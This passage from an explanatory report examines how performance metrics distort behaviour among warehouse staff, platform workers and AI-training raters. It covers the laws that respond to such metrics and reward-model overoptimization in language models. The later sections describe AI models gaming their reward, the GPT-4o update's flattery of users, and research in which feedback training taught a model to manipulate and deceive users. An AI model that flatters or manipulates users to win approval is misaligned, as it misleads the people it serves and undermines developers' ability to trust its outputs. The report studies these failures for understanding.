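Shopify also renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Thawar now finds developers' cost per token more useful than their total spending, because those with expensive tokens turned out to be doing in-depth work. Cost per token would probably stop indicating in-depth work if Shopify rewarded it, since anyone could raise theirs by using the most expensive model for simple jobs.

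Other companies are trying to count results. Salesforce introduced "Agentic Work Units", which are meant to measure the work AI completes, however many tokens it takes. Amazon has adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. Both measures are closer to what the companies want than a token count, but people can still game them. A Salesforce employee might divide one job into several units. An Amazon engineer could still score well after giving AI a task that would be quicker by hand, provided the code was useful.

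Conaway recommends looking at whole teams and at measures such as the cost of each accepted change and how much code needs redoing. Team measures could also reveal work that one person's AI use creates for others. In September Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained of "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that colleagues then have to spend time reviewing. The team's figures would include that lost time, even if the sender's own figures looked excellent.

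Amazon's October memo tries to reassure people who use AI less. If current tools do not help an engineer's work, it says, "that is a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document the reasons and take them to a manager. This could reduce the pressure to inflate token counts if managers accept the explanations. But the memo also directs managers' attention to the 10th percentile, and some teams will be at the bottom however much AI everyone uses.

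## Laws on disclosure, quotas and appeal

Until recently, employers and platforms mostly decided what to tell workers about their scores and whether to listen to complaints. Legislators in Europe and some American states have begun to set rules. Some rules require employers to explain how software scores workers or to let workers appeal to a person. Others limit what employers may measure, or give workers a say before employers introduce a system. Each kind of rule changes what workers can do about a score, and so how they are likely to react to it.

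### How common the software is

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the best international figures on the use of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. Between June and August 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked mid-level managers at 6,047 firms whether they used such software. All of them answered for workplaces of at least 20 people. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports the results for the United States and the combined results for France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

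| What firms use software for | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Tracking the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Monitoring the content or tone of conversations, calls or emails | 55% | 6% |
| Showing a performance leaderboard | about 50% | 7% |

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists "sanction poor work performance" as one of 15 uses but does not specify the penalties. It also counts software that only partly automates a manager's task. A firm could therefore answer yes whether its software suspends people by itself or only flags slow workers for a manager to warn, so the 67% is not the share of American firms in which software punishes workers on its own.

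The survey also counts firms, and a firm may use a tool on only some of its staff. Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), from the Brussels office of Finnish trade unions, cites a European survey in which 19% of workers said that software monitored their performance. But workers may not know whether they are monitored. UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management* describes a union survey in which 34% of respondents, mostly in technology and telecoms, could not say whether their workplace used such tools.

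Stan attributes the gap between America and Europe to the law. The OECD brief makes a weaker claim, listing regulation alongside the attitudes of firms and workers and negotiation between them. Only 1% of Japanese firms used software for sanctions, so a country can have a low rate without EU law. The survey took place before the EU's new rules on AI and platform work applied, so those rules can't explain the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, had applied since 2018 and may explain part of it.

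### Telling workers how they are judged

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers about 43 million people who find work through apps. It requires platforms to tell them the main parameters behind automated decisions and the relative importance of each. This would probably apply to a secret score like the one Rahman studied, if the freelancer worked in the EU. A platform could still withhold its exact formula.

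EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Until the remaining countries act, most platform workers will find it hard to use these rights against a company.

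California's AB 701, in force since January 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give each worker a written description of any quota and the penalty for missing it. Workers can also ask for the last 90 days of their own speed records. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon later passed their own warehouse quota laws.

These laws work best when the quota is a fixed number. In 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon disputed the fine and said it had no fixed quotas, which is consistent with its account that it compares workers each week with colleagues doing the same job. Under that kind of comparison, nobody can know in advance exactly how fast a worker must go to stay out of the bottom 5% that week.

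The fine shows that the state enforced the law, but there is little evidence on whether workers then slowed down, took more breaks or were hurt less often. The five states' laws took effect at different times, so researchers could compare injury rates in warehouses before and after each one.

Broader American proposals have had less success. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 7, a bill that would have required employers to tell workers about automated decision systems and barred them from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Newsom objected that the notice rules would cover even harmless tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) reports that state proposals on pay set by algorithms still focus on bans and basic notice requirements.

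### What disclosure costs

Disclosure helps workers find mistakes, but it can also show them how to avoid detection. The balance depends on what the employer discloses. Workers can use their own records to check whether the software missed an hour of work or logged a false break, while the scoring formula shows them which behaviour triggers a penalty.

Suppose a company's software flags 100 workers for poor performance, and 30 of them have done nothing wrong. Suppose also that disclosure has these effects:

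| What workers can see | Workers wrongly penalised | Poor performers who escape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 0 |
| Their own records | 12 | 5 |
| Their records and the full formula | 6 | 20 |

Showing people their records spares 18 innocent workers and lets five poor performers escape. Showing them the formula as well spares six more innocent workers but lets another 15 poor performers escape. Disclosing the formula is therefore worthwhile only if a wrongful penalty does at least two and a half times as much harm as a missed case. It could easily do that much harm if workers are dismissed for slow work, but it may not if the software is used to detect fraud.

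The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because an employer rarely knows which flags are wrong. They also leave out how honest workers benefit from knowing where to put their effort.

A law that only requires employers to tell people that AI will assess them may be the worst option. Such a notice doesn't help anyone correct an error, but it can still lead people to present themselves as more analytical, which is known as the AI assessment effect. If the law also required employers to state the criteria, people would at least not have to guess what they are being assessed on.

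Employers could instead disclose the details to an inspector. The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that payroll and scheduling systems keep a "decision trail" recording the data used, the rule applied, any changes, and who made or approved them. An inspector could then find a faulty rule without revealing it to people who might exploit it. The trail would also record managers' manual corrections, like those behind some Amazon workers' rates. But inspectors check a few employers at a time, whereas every worker has a reason to check their own pay.

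### An appeal to a person

The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by software when they seriously affect someone. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under the regulation. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, explains that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with no human involved.

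Uber is appealing the fine. The company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

That figure is a poor measure of how much the ratings influenced drivers, because a threat can change the behaviour of thousands of people who never suffer the penalty, as with the American drivers who feared for their jobs if their ratings fell below 4.7 stars. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe research by their organisation, Human Rights Watch, in a dozen countries. Drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings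 and put their accounts at risk.

A quick appeal should make it easier to refuse such a ride. Suppose a driver earns $700 a week, a refusal adds one percentage point to the risk of deactivation, and a deactivated driver needs 20 weeks to find equally good work. The expected cost of refusing is then $140. An appeal that always succeeds reduces this to $70 if it takes ten weeks and to $14 if it takes two. The directive gives platforms two weeks to answer a request for review and allows only a human to suspend or dismiss someone.

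Appeals overturn many decisions. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. People with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, and the survey does not show whether workers who trusted the appeal process behaved differently.

The EU's AI Act will extend human oversight to other workplaces. It classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, or helps decide promotions and dismissals, as high-risk. From December 2027 employers will have to assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it. But the Act covers only AI, so it may not cover a warehouse rate that simply divides scans by hours. Stan reports that most of the tools in the OECD survey are not AI.

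A human reviewer also needs to understand the score. Among managers who used algorithmic management, 27% told the OECD that they had seen problems following the logic of its decisions, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A reviewer who doesn't understand the score may approve whatever the software recommends.

Even a competent reviewer changes workers' incentives. At Amazon, the outcome of a query about idle time depended partly on how well the worker got on with the manager, so workers had a reason to get their managers to like them. British call-centre agents felt less negative about AI scores that managers could correct, but this does not show that they handled calls differently.

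### Limits on what employers may measure

When a measure is banned, workers no longer have a reason to react to it, although their employer may replace it with another. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers call centres that use voice recognition to track whether their agents are angry.

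The ban does not cover all sentiment scoring. Under the guidelines, a call centre may still track its customers' emotions by voice, and software that infers emotion from written text alone is not using biometric data. An employer could therefore stop analysing an agent's tone and grade the transcript instead. Agents can choose their words more easily than they can control their voices, so the transcript score may be easier to game. It may also be fairer to people with an unusual accent or manner of speaking, as long as the transcription is accurate.

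The Platform Work Directive goes further for the people it covers, barring platforms from processing data from any source on a worker's emotional or psychological state. A 2024 OECD survey found that only 6% of firms in the four European countries monitored the content or tone of conversations, so the bans may have affected few firms. Repeating the survey would show whether that share has since fallen.

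In December 2023, France's data protection regulator, CNIL, fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million for breaking privacy law in its tracking of warehouse work. Two years later, the country's highest administrative court reduced the fine to €15 million and allowed three measures that the regulator had found unlawful, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

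The first of the three, called the "stow machine gun", flags workers who scan two items less than 1.25 seconds apart while storing goods. The second records when a scanner is inactive for more than ten minutes, and the third covers the time just before and after a break. The court accepted that the first was meant to catch errors and did not force anyone to work at a particular speed. It accepted the second partly because that measure did not count shorter pauses.

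The court reasoned about what each measure records, but workers may still react in ways the measures do not record. A stower who knows the threshold could scan ten identical books 1.3 seconds apart, which takes under 12 seconds and triggers no flag even if the count is wrong. An eight-minute rest would not appear in the idle-time data either, but a worker might cut it to five minutes to be safe.

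Amazon lost on data retention because the court ruled that it had not justified storing every indicator for 31 days. Deleting records sooner makes it harder for a manager to build a case against a worker from old mistakes. It can also remove the evidence a worker needs to challenge a penalty, which is why California gives workers access to 90 days of records. A rule could serve both purposes by requiring employers to delete routine data quickly but keep any data they have used against a worker until the deadline for an appeal has passed.

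AB 701 limits quotas as well as requiring employers to disclose them. Employers may not set a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety laws. Suppose the target is 250 items an hour over an eight-hour shift, with no time subtracted for breaks. Two ten-minute rests and two five-minute bathroom trips leave seven and a half hours, so the worker must handle about 267 items an hour to meet the target. The employer has not forbidden the breaks, but each one raises the pace required for the rest of the shift. It is harder to determine whether such a quota "prevents" breaks than whether the employer disclosed it.

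Courts have also limited what a score may count against someone. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the food-delivery company Deliveroo, whose system gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. Such a system gives riders a reason to work while ill and to avoid striking, whether or not the company intended that.

### A say before adoption

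Rules on disclosure, appeals and limits mostly let the employer design the performance measure. Consultation gives workers a chance to change it before they have to react to it. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. The AI Act requires employers only to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, which need not involve negotiation.

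Some experimental evidence supports consultation. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an experiment in three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated management system whose settings affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives agreed on a design that they judged would keep the productivity gains and improve jobs. Because they were judging a simulation, the experiment does not show how people would behave after months under the agreed system. Milanez recommends further studies with more participants, industries and countries.

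Germany also has a long tradition of works councils, and consultation may achieve less where managers are not used to it. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63% of firms in the employer survey said they consulted workers, but that these firms mainly consulted managers. It also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions.

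Workers could use that influence to get a measure that is easy to satisfy, and an employer might reasonably resist. But workers also know things a designer may not, such as which items take two people to lift or which callers are angry before anyone answers. If the measure leaves those out, workers can improve their scores only by avoiding the work.

European unions want binding rules on algorithmic management in every industry. David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, told Finunions that the directive protects platform workers well but that algorithmic management affects a much wider group. The European Commission planned to present a Quality Jobs Act in December 2026, and unions hoped it would include a right to be involved before an employer introduces new AI systems.

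## Data workers whose ratings train AI

Data workers produce the ratings and examples that AI models learn from, so a performance measure that changes how they work can also change how a model behaves. When a measure distorts the work of a packer or a call-centre agent, by contrast, the harm falls mainly on the worker, the employer and the customers.

### Who does the work

Data workers label images and text, write example answers and judge what models produce. In a typical comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A developer uses many such choices to train a reward model to predict which outputs people will prefer. The developer then trains another model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers also use ratings to test models before and after release.

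Large AI companies get much of this work through contractors. The most detailed recent account of American data workers is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity. It combines a survey of 160 data workers with 15 interviews, all from April to July 2025. Respondents worked for 28 companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize, and earned a median of $15 an hour. The union found them through social media and workers' networks, which probably attracted people with complaints.

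GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, describes a growing workforce of data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups are also paying white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people training AI include underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees and professionals facing layoffs.

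### Paying for agreement

When a company asks raters which of two answers is better, it often has no correct choice to check their ratings against. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists two common substitutes: how often raters agree with one another, and how often they agree with "gold" answers chosen by the developer's designers. Companies can hide the gold items among ordinary tasks so that raters do not know when they are being tested.

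Agreement among raters can be a very poor proxy for accuracy. Suppose five raters compare the same 100 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. On each pair, a rater has a 30% chance of reading both answers properly and choosing the better one, and otherwise picks the longer one. The company pays 10 cents for each choice that matches the majority.

Suppose a rater has read both answers and can see that the shorter one is better. If she reports this, she earns the money only if at least two of the other four raters also chose the shorter answer, which happens 35% of the time. If she picks the longer answer, she earns it 92% of the time. Her expected pay is therefore 3.5 cents for answering honestly, compared with 9.2 cents for going along with the others. This gives her good reason to pick the longer answer, and then to stop reading, because she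 can see at a glance which answer is longer.

| How the five raters choose | How often two raters agree | Majority choices that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All read and report honestly | 100% | 100 of 100 |
| Each has a 30% chance of reading and reporting honestly | 83% | about 67 of 100 |
| All pick the longer answer | 100% | 60 of 100 |

In the last row, a reward model could predict every label by counting words. The labels contain no other information about quality, so a model trained to raise that reward model's score would learn to write longer answers. A developer who tracked only agreement would think the labels had improved from the second row to the third.

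The result reverses if most raters are careful. If raters have a 70% chance of reading properly, the honest choice earns 9.2 cents and the longer answer earns 3.5. Paying for agreement therefore strengthens whatever most raters already do. Removing raters who often disagree has a similar effect. It removes those who click at random, but in a careless group it also removes the few who read.

Hidden test items can restore the incentive to be honest. In the example, a rater gains 5.7 cents by following the majority whenever the shorter answer is better. If one pair in ten is a test, deducting more than about 57 cents for each wrong test answer makes honesty the better choice.

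Scoring raters against official answers works only if those answers are right. A GlobalLogic worker told the union that raters had to reach 97% accuracy using guidelines that did not cover the range of AI responses they saw. If the official answers are wrong on 5% of the test items, a rater who judges every item correctly scores 95% and fails, so raters have to guess what the designers think in order to pass.

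Raters may not know which measure determines their standing. Only 14% of the survey's respondents found the criteria for staying in good standing completely clear, and 31% had been suspended at some point, usually without pay. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, said the platform's justification for revealing little about suspensions is that it helps stop scammers. Opaque scores for freelancers are commonly defended on the same grounds.

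### Time limits

In the union's survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an average estimated time for each task. More than half of them said this time was often too short to do the task accurately.

One Telus worker described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. A worker who took ten minutes would still get paid for five. At a nominal $14 an hour, that cuts the effective wage to $7 an hour, and watching the full three-hour video would cut it to less than 40 cents. A former worker at Outlier, another AI training platform, had five minutes to read, grade and comment on essay-length text.

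Raters can judge length, layout and a confident tone in seconds, but checking a fact may take several minutes. Time limits therefore favour answers that look good at a glance. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. In the example, time pressure would lower the 30% chance that a rater reads properly, and the agreement bonus would then discourage the remaining careful raters.

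Time limits also affect which tasks people do. More than 60% of respondents said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them on because the time limit was too short, and 33% said they did so every week. If careful raters skip the long tasks, less careful raters may supply most of the labels for those tasks.

Android Authority reports that raters of Google's Gemini model used to be told to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths. In late 2024, according to the union's report, Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who knows no medicine can still judge whether a medical answer is clear. But if the developer treats that rating as a judgment of the whole answer, a clear but wrong answer may score higher than a clumsy but correct one.

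Raters were already under pressure in 2023. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* covers a Bloomberg investigation from that year of people who reviewed answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, at "breakneck speeds". The pressure may increase when contractors compete for business. One worker told the union that the person in charge of rating projects for Google had said in a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job", because the contractor had not yet won the project.

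Contractors have a legitimate reason to set time limits, because people on hourly pay could otherwise take as long as they liked. OpenAI told AFP that it takes appropriate action for breach of contract when its conditions are not met. But an AI company may not learn of a problem if raters are afraid to report it. AFP also reports that in September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people who had helped train Gemini, after several had complained about pay differences, though the timing alone does not prove retaliation. Earlier that year, Fortune (2025) covered a labour complaint in which a team leader of Google "super-raters" said that GlobalLogic had introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions.

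These accounts show that raters have reasons to rush, but they don't measure how much rushing worsens the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which proposes auditing raters' working conditions, says that direct evidence from preference ranking is still limited. A developer could measure the effect by randomly assigning raters either five or fifteen minutes for the same comparisons and checking both groups' choices against an expert's.

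Changing how annotators are paid may help. *Counting on Consensus* recommends hourly rates based on how long tasks actually take. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) paid its seven internal annotators by the hour and its 40 external ones for each accepted conversation. Paying only for accepted work discourages carelessness but gives annotators a reason to write whatever the reviewer likes. The two groups also differed in age and experience, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of pay.

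### A score for moving the mouse

Some employers also track workers' activity. In the blog post series *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes joining an AI training site in late 2025 and having to install software that tracked time and scored productivity. The software apparently counted mouse movement as work, and workers who scored below 65% risked restricted access to tasks.

Salomons began moving the mouse while reading and between typed sentences, and stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos. Moving the mouse wasted a little effort, but avoiding those tasks could affect the data more if other careful workers also avoided the tasks that required the most thought. This is one person's testimony about an unnamed company, and Salomons inferred how the software worked from its scores.

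### Workers who use AI to do the task

Data workers can also save time by using a language model to do the work, in which case the developer pays for human data but receives the model's output. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers doing a summarizing task used a language model.

A follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested ways to prevent this. The researchers asked people on Prolific to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell AI-written summaries from ones people had written before ChatGPT existed, and estimated that about 30% of workers used AI when nobody told them not to. They then randomly assigned 720 people to different instructions and obstacles.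 The table shows estimated AI use in six of the nine groups.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Disabling pasting alone made little difference. AI use nearly halved only when the researchers combined an obstacle with a direct request. Each group had about 80 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

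The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' key terms, 40% compared with 31%, but were more alike. They might therefore suit a company that only wants good summaries, but not a developer who wants to learn how different people write. The developer would also be training its model partly on another model's output.

Newer estimates of AI use vary widely. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They suspected participants of using AI if they admitted it or repeatedly copied and pasted text in suspicious ways. This group made up 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 19%. It also doesn't show that AI use has fallen since 2023, because giving an opinion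 is easier than the 2023 task of summarizing a medical abstract.

On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin also tried disabling copy and paste. Suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were now poor, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. Apparently, some people who could not paste an answer wrote a poor one instead.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed at least one AI-written answer, and some researchers may have missed them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in this survey.

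Researchers' methods of detecting AI use are not very reliable. Of the 44, 28 treated unusually fast completion as a sign of it. Pasting saved time in the caption experiment. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance.

All these studies looked at written answers. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better only has to click a button, so there is no pasted text to find. If several raters ask the same chatbot, they will also tend to agree, so a company that pays for agreement would reward them.

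### What quality control achieves

Combining several ratings works well against independent mistakes. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. Combining ratings helps much less if the raters share a habit, such as preferring longer answers, or consult the same chatbot.

Simple checks still catch some careless workers. In Xu and Malkin's survey, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice reading check, compared with 91% of the others, even though leading chatbots could answer it. The suspected users may have used AI for the written questions and clicked through the rest. The choice of platform made a larger difference. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked not to use AI were suspected of using it.

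Detecting AI-written answers helps only if researchers act on it. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed such answers, 57% excluded them, but 14% had kept some in their data without treating them differently. Rejecting suspected answers may also deny payment to honest workers who write like a chatbot.

### How far AI has replaced human raters

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparison. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) found that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at classifying tweets and news articles. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price of a crowd worker's label. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) notes that models match or beat crowd workers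 on many language tasks, but that most of the studies involved assigning labels, not complex judgment.

Models have improved much since then, so AI can probably now do much of the routine labelling that companies once bought from crowd workers. Companies were still recruiting professionals in 2026, so AI has not replaced people entirely. Nobody can accurately calculate the share of labelling that AI now does, because companies publish too little to establish even how many data workers there are. In the union's survey, 36% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace them in their own jobs.

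An AI rater is not paid and has no incentive to skip a long video. But if one model rates every answer and that model favors longer answers, the bias will affect all the labels, and agreement among its ratings will not reveal it. To find such an error, a developer needs some judgments from people who have enough time to read both answers and no financial incentive to guess how others will rate them.

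## AI models optimized for human approval

Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that people would rate more highly. This puts the model in roughly the position of a worker whose score depends on other people's approval. Researchers can study this more directly in models than in workers, because they can copy a model, optimize each copy by a different amount and see when its answers get worse.

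### From preferences to a score

A reward model reads a question and an answer and produces one number. Developers usually fit it to raters' comparisons with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the two answers' scores. If the scores are equal, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' actual choices as closely as possible. Like a law school ranking, the model combines different qualities, such as accuracy, politeness and length, into one score. But nobody chooses the weights, which come from the raters' preferences.

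A developer can then raise the score in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the model writes *n* answers to each question and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself so that it is more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

Both methods move the answers away from those the starting model would have given. Researchers measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the models differ more. For best-of-*n* selection, the divergence equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 when choosing from 10 answers and 5.9 when choosing from 1,000.

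### When a higher score means a worse answer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a developer can raise the score before the answers get worse. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

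At first they had. After a certain point, the gold score fell even as the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-*n* selection, the gold score followed the formula

true reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, *α* is how fast optimization pays off at first and *β* is how fast the benefit wears away. The reward peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and then falls. The table shows an invented case in which *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25.

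| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers takes 6,000 times as much computation as choosing from 10 and gives a worse result. Gao and colleagues settled on their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its prediction for 60,000.

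The curve has the same shape as in the example of a worker paid for speed, where the score and the true value rose together until the worker spent too little effort on care. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may give high scores to absurdly long ones. Random errors in the scores would not be enough to produce the curve. In the simplest case, where the score is the true reward plus random noise, choosing higher-scoring answers wastes some effort but never makes the answers worse on average.

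Bigger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way, though a slightly different formula described the curve.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old, but later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites work showing that combining several reward models reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. It also cites a study that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, with no separate reward model.

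They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. The smaller of log *M* and *K* sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons should stop optimizing early. In the experiments, *M* went from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √log *M* by only 40%. A formula using log *M* fitted some of the results about as well, and it also implies that extra comparisons help less and less.

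Both studies used a fixed gold model in place of human raters, who can get tired, rush to meet a time limit or favor answers that flatter them. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because human labels can differ from what people want. Training on human ratings can therefore go wrong in a second way, when the model gets better at producing answers that raters like than answers that help them.

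### Why approval can reward agreement

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) explains that when raters choose the better of two answers, they tend to see agreement with the user's stated opinion as a sign of quality. A reward model fitted to their choices can then score agreement highly for its own sake, and training on those scores makes the AI model agree more. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy."

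The same paper's claim that no amount of preference data can fix this seems too strong. A developer could collect comparisons in which the agreeable answer is wrong and give raters enough time to discover the error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) instead proposes changing the training so that the model does not agree with users more often after it than before.

Sycophancy also has sources other than training on approval. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 families of open models through 741 saved stages of training. They gave each model an initial verdict on a moral question and tested whether it abandoned the verdict when a user disagreed. Most families already yielded to the user before the later training stages, which use example answers and human preferences. Those stages made some models yield more and others less on average,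 but they largely determined which questions each model yielded on. Two models can therefore have the same average sycophancy score but fail on different questions.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of excessive approval-seeking followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT began offering "uncritical praise for virtually any user idea", according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

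OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

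An invented example shows how giving users' ratings more weight can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose the main signal gives the candid answer 8 points and the flattering one 5, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. If users' ratings carry 20% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. The lead switches at about 43%, even though the scores from each signal stay the same.

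Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But those tests measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, so the company was partly checking the model with the same kind of signal it had trained the model to increase. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company decided to trust the users' reactions instead.

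The flattery also went against OpenAI's written policy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, had a whole section against sycophancy. OpenAI still rewarded behavior that didn't match this policy.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when users come to regret being flattered, but not when they never find out that the advice was bad. OpenAI later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good, which addresses that gap more directly if the testers notice the problem.

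### Learning which users to manipulate

Several months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on user ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

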